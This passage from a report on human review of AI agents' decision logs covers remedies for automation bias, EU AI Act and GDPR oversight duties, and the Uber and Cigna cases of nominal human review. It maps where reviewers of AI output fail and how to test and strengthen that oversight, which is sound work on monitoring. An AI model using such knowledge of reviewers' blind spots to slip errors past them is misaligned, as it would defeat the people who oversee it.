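| Remedy | Evidence | Status for agents' decision logs |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous planted errors | More hits in laboratory searches, sometimes with more false alarms | Proposed |
| Independent second reading | Mixed results in laboratory searches | Proposed |
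| Judging before seeing the agent's answer | Reduced reliance on wrong AI advice in an experiment | Proposed |
| Picking the most doubtful entry | Worked in a laboratory search, but not once people had to confirm their choice | Untested |
| Rotation, breaks and smaller batches | Indirect, from research on fatigue and attention | Proposed |
| Time and authority to reverse decisions | Little direct testing, but no error gets reversed without them | Proposed, and part of some legal tests |

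Some breast screening programs use independent second readings as standard practice. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if they disagree, a third decides. Two reviewers of a purchasing log who each caught 35% of errors would together catch 58% (1 − 0.65²) if their misses were independent, but still only 35% if they missed the same errors.

The evidence is divided on which is closer to the truth. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment in which a target that one searcher missed was usually missed by the other too. Becker and colleagues cite that result and another in which double reading reduced the effect of rarity. The two readers should at least work without seeing each other's verdicts, and they will probably miss fewer of the same things if they know different things. For the fire-door hinge, a purchasing clerk and a building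 engineer are a better pair than two clerks.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also compared second reading with planted targets. In the planted version, each image had one initial reader instead of two, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. With blurred shapes that imitated tumors, people found more targets but raised nearly three times as many false alarms, so they were no better at telling images with targets from those without. The researchers advised against a clinical trial because a false alarm rate of about 20% would be too high for cancer screening. In a purchasing review, where a false alarm may only mean looking up a filter size, finding more errors could be worth the extra false alarms.

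A team can also measure the catch rate without planted errors, for example by having a second reviewer reread a month of entries without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts.

| | Errors found |
|---|---|
| First reviewer | 12 |
| Second reviewer | 10 |
| Found by both | 6 |

The first reviewer caught six of the ten errors that the second one found, or 60%. If the 12 errors the first reviewer found are 60% of the total, there were about 20. These estimates are too optimistic if some errors are hard for everyone to find. If the entries also contained 20 uncertified parts that neither reviewer knew how to recognize, the true total would be 40 and the first reviewer's catch rate only 30%.

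Another remedy is to have reviewers decide for themselves before they see what the agent chose. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In one, people gave their own answer first; in another, they saw the suggestion only if they requested it; and in the third, they had to wait for it. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing suggestions and explanations immediately, but they didn't eliminate it. People also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most.

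For a supplier choice, the software could show the instruction and both quotes, ask the reviewer to pick one, and then reveal the agent's choice and rationale. A reviewer who picks Supplier A then has to work out why the agent picked B, and can't approve the choice just because the sentence about Thursday sounds plausible. This takes longer than reading the rationale, so it suits the eight consequential decisions better than the paper orders. It also works only if the screen shows enough information to decide.

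Asking reviewers to pick the most doubtful entry in each group of ten may help with the routine entries. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. This eliminated the tendency to miss rare targets. The method would be useless in airport screening, because every bag would produce a suspect, but in a log review it adds only two closer checks to a sample of 20. When people in a later experiment had to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target, the tendency returned. The reviewer should therefore check the chosen entry by looking something up, such as the hinge's certificate, and not by rereading the entry.

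Rotation, breaks and batch size have less direct support. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, including versions of the same task with and without AI, and sharing long reviews among several people. They also suggest presenting related actions as one unit, which would put the filter order and the installer's booking side by side. These ideas are plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't test them on agents' logs. Splitting material up isn't enough by itself. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw half of each display at a time missed rare targets just as often. That result is little evidence on whether four sessions of ten entries would beat one session of 40. A company could test this with planted errors.

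Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers know the subject, don't benefit from approving the output and don't face targets for volume. Authority matters because a reviewer can catch an error and still be unable to fix it. Suppose the reviewer spots the wrong filter size at half past eight, but only the purchasing manager, who is traveling until two, can cancel orders. The supplier ships at noon, and a $200 cancellation becomes a $900 return. A manager can test for this by placing a small refundable order, asking the reviewer to reverse it and timing how long that takes.

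### What European law asks

The main logging and oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that buys air filters probably isn't one. High-risk systems must automatically record events throughout their lifetime, and suppliers and users generally have to keep those logs for at least six months. Such logs are closer to what this report calls the action trace than to the decision log, so a list of choices written by the agent would probably not be enough.

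The Act also requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against automation bias, interpret outputs, and intervene or override. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or other biometric features, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act sets no minimum review time or catch rate.

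These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

People are still discussing how a company could prove that its oversight is effective. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 post on a European Commission forum, Thokozile Phiri points out that many organizations can show that someone overrode an AI system, but few can show what that person saw at the time. A commenter adds that nobody can tell afterward whether a decision was still reversible unless the software recorded it at that moment. These are personal opinions with no legal force, but the purchasing company could easily act on them by saving a copy of each entry as the reviewer saw it,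 along with the time left to cancel.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It wouldn't cover an order for filters, but it might apply if the agent cut off a self-employed installer for suspected fraud. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that official guidance, much as Britain's ICO does, requires human involvement to be more than symbolic and the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

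Where the GDPR allows a fully automated decision, for example with the person's explicit consent, that person generally has the right to ask for a human to review it afterward. This review is a safeguard, but the decision still counts as automated, so later review alone wouldn't take the installer's case out of Article 22.

### The Uber drivers

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a claim by four drivers whose accounts Uber had shut down for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber said that software had detected possible fraud and that two members of its risk team had then decided each case. Internal rules required them to consider facts beyond the software's signal.

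The appeal court rejected this argument for three of the drivers, though the lower court had accepted the reviews. Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the appeal court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The appeal court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side, and Uber didn't explain how its staff had influenced the result. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures of the team speaking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent.

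The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough.

The court found that Uber had failed to show that its staff reviewed the files in a meaningful way, though it did not find that they never read them. Written procedures and two reviewers per case were not enough to show meaningful review, although a single conversation was. A company that wants its reviews to be accepted as meaningful should keep evidence of what reviewers did in particular cases, such as whom they contacted, what they learned and which decisions they changed.

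The ruling also gives companies a reason to exaggerate how much their reviews matter. Metikoš points out that the court limited the right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR to solely automated decisions. A company that persuades a court that its reviewers matter can therefore avoid explaining its software under that article. Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's regulator read the same rule more broadly in 2020.

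In October 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay two drivers €584,000 for failing to comply with the ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023).

A much larger penalty followed in 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers, as France's regulator reports in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority examined conduct between 2018 and 2022 and found that drivers could be suspended automatically for suspected fraud or low ratings. Its deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Unlike the 2023 complaint about reviews that meant too little, this one was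 mainly about decisions that took effect without any review. Uber strongly disagrees and plans to appeal. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") at the American health insurer Cigna. Software compared the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors signed off on denials in batches. Citing internal documents, the reporters wrote that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work. Cigna disputed the account, and the dispute is still unresolved.

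Patients then sued in a federal court in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". They argue that California law requires an individual examination of each claim. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal law on employee benefits, or that PxDx is an "algorithm".

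Cigna won part of the case in March 2025, when the court dismissed one type of claim for all the plaintiffs and two others for three of them. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* explains that some claims came too late, and that the judge accepted Cigna's argument that PxDx hadn't led to the denials for those three. These rulings concern who may sue and for what, and don't decide whether the doctors' reviews were meaningful.

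Two named plaintiffs remained as of August 12, 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from that month shows that both sides were still gathering evidence and that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages. It also mentions a parallel class action in Connecticut. The claim that Cigna's doctors signed without reviewing is therefore still an allegation.

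If the 1.2-second average is right, the doctors probably couldn't have read individual files. Cigna might still argue that the software's comparison was reliable enough for simple claims, and the average doesn't show whether it was. An auditor could test this outside the payment system by adding copies of past claims to a batch, choosing claims where the diagnosis code doesn't match the treatment but the patient's file clearly justifies it. The share of those claims that the doctors pull out would show how much their signatures add to the software's result.
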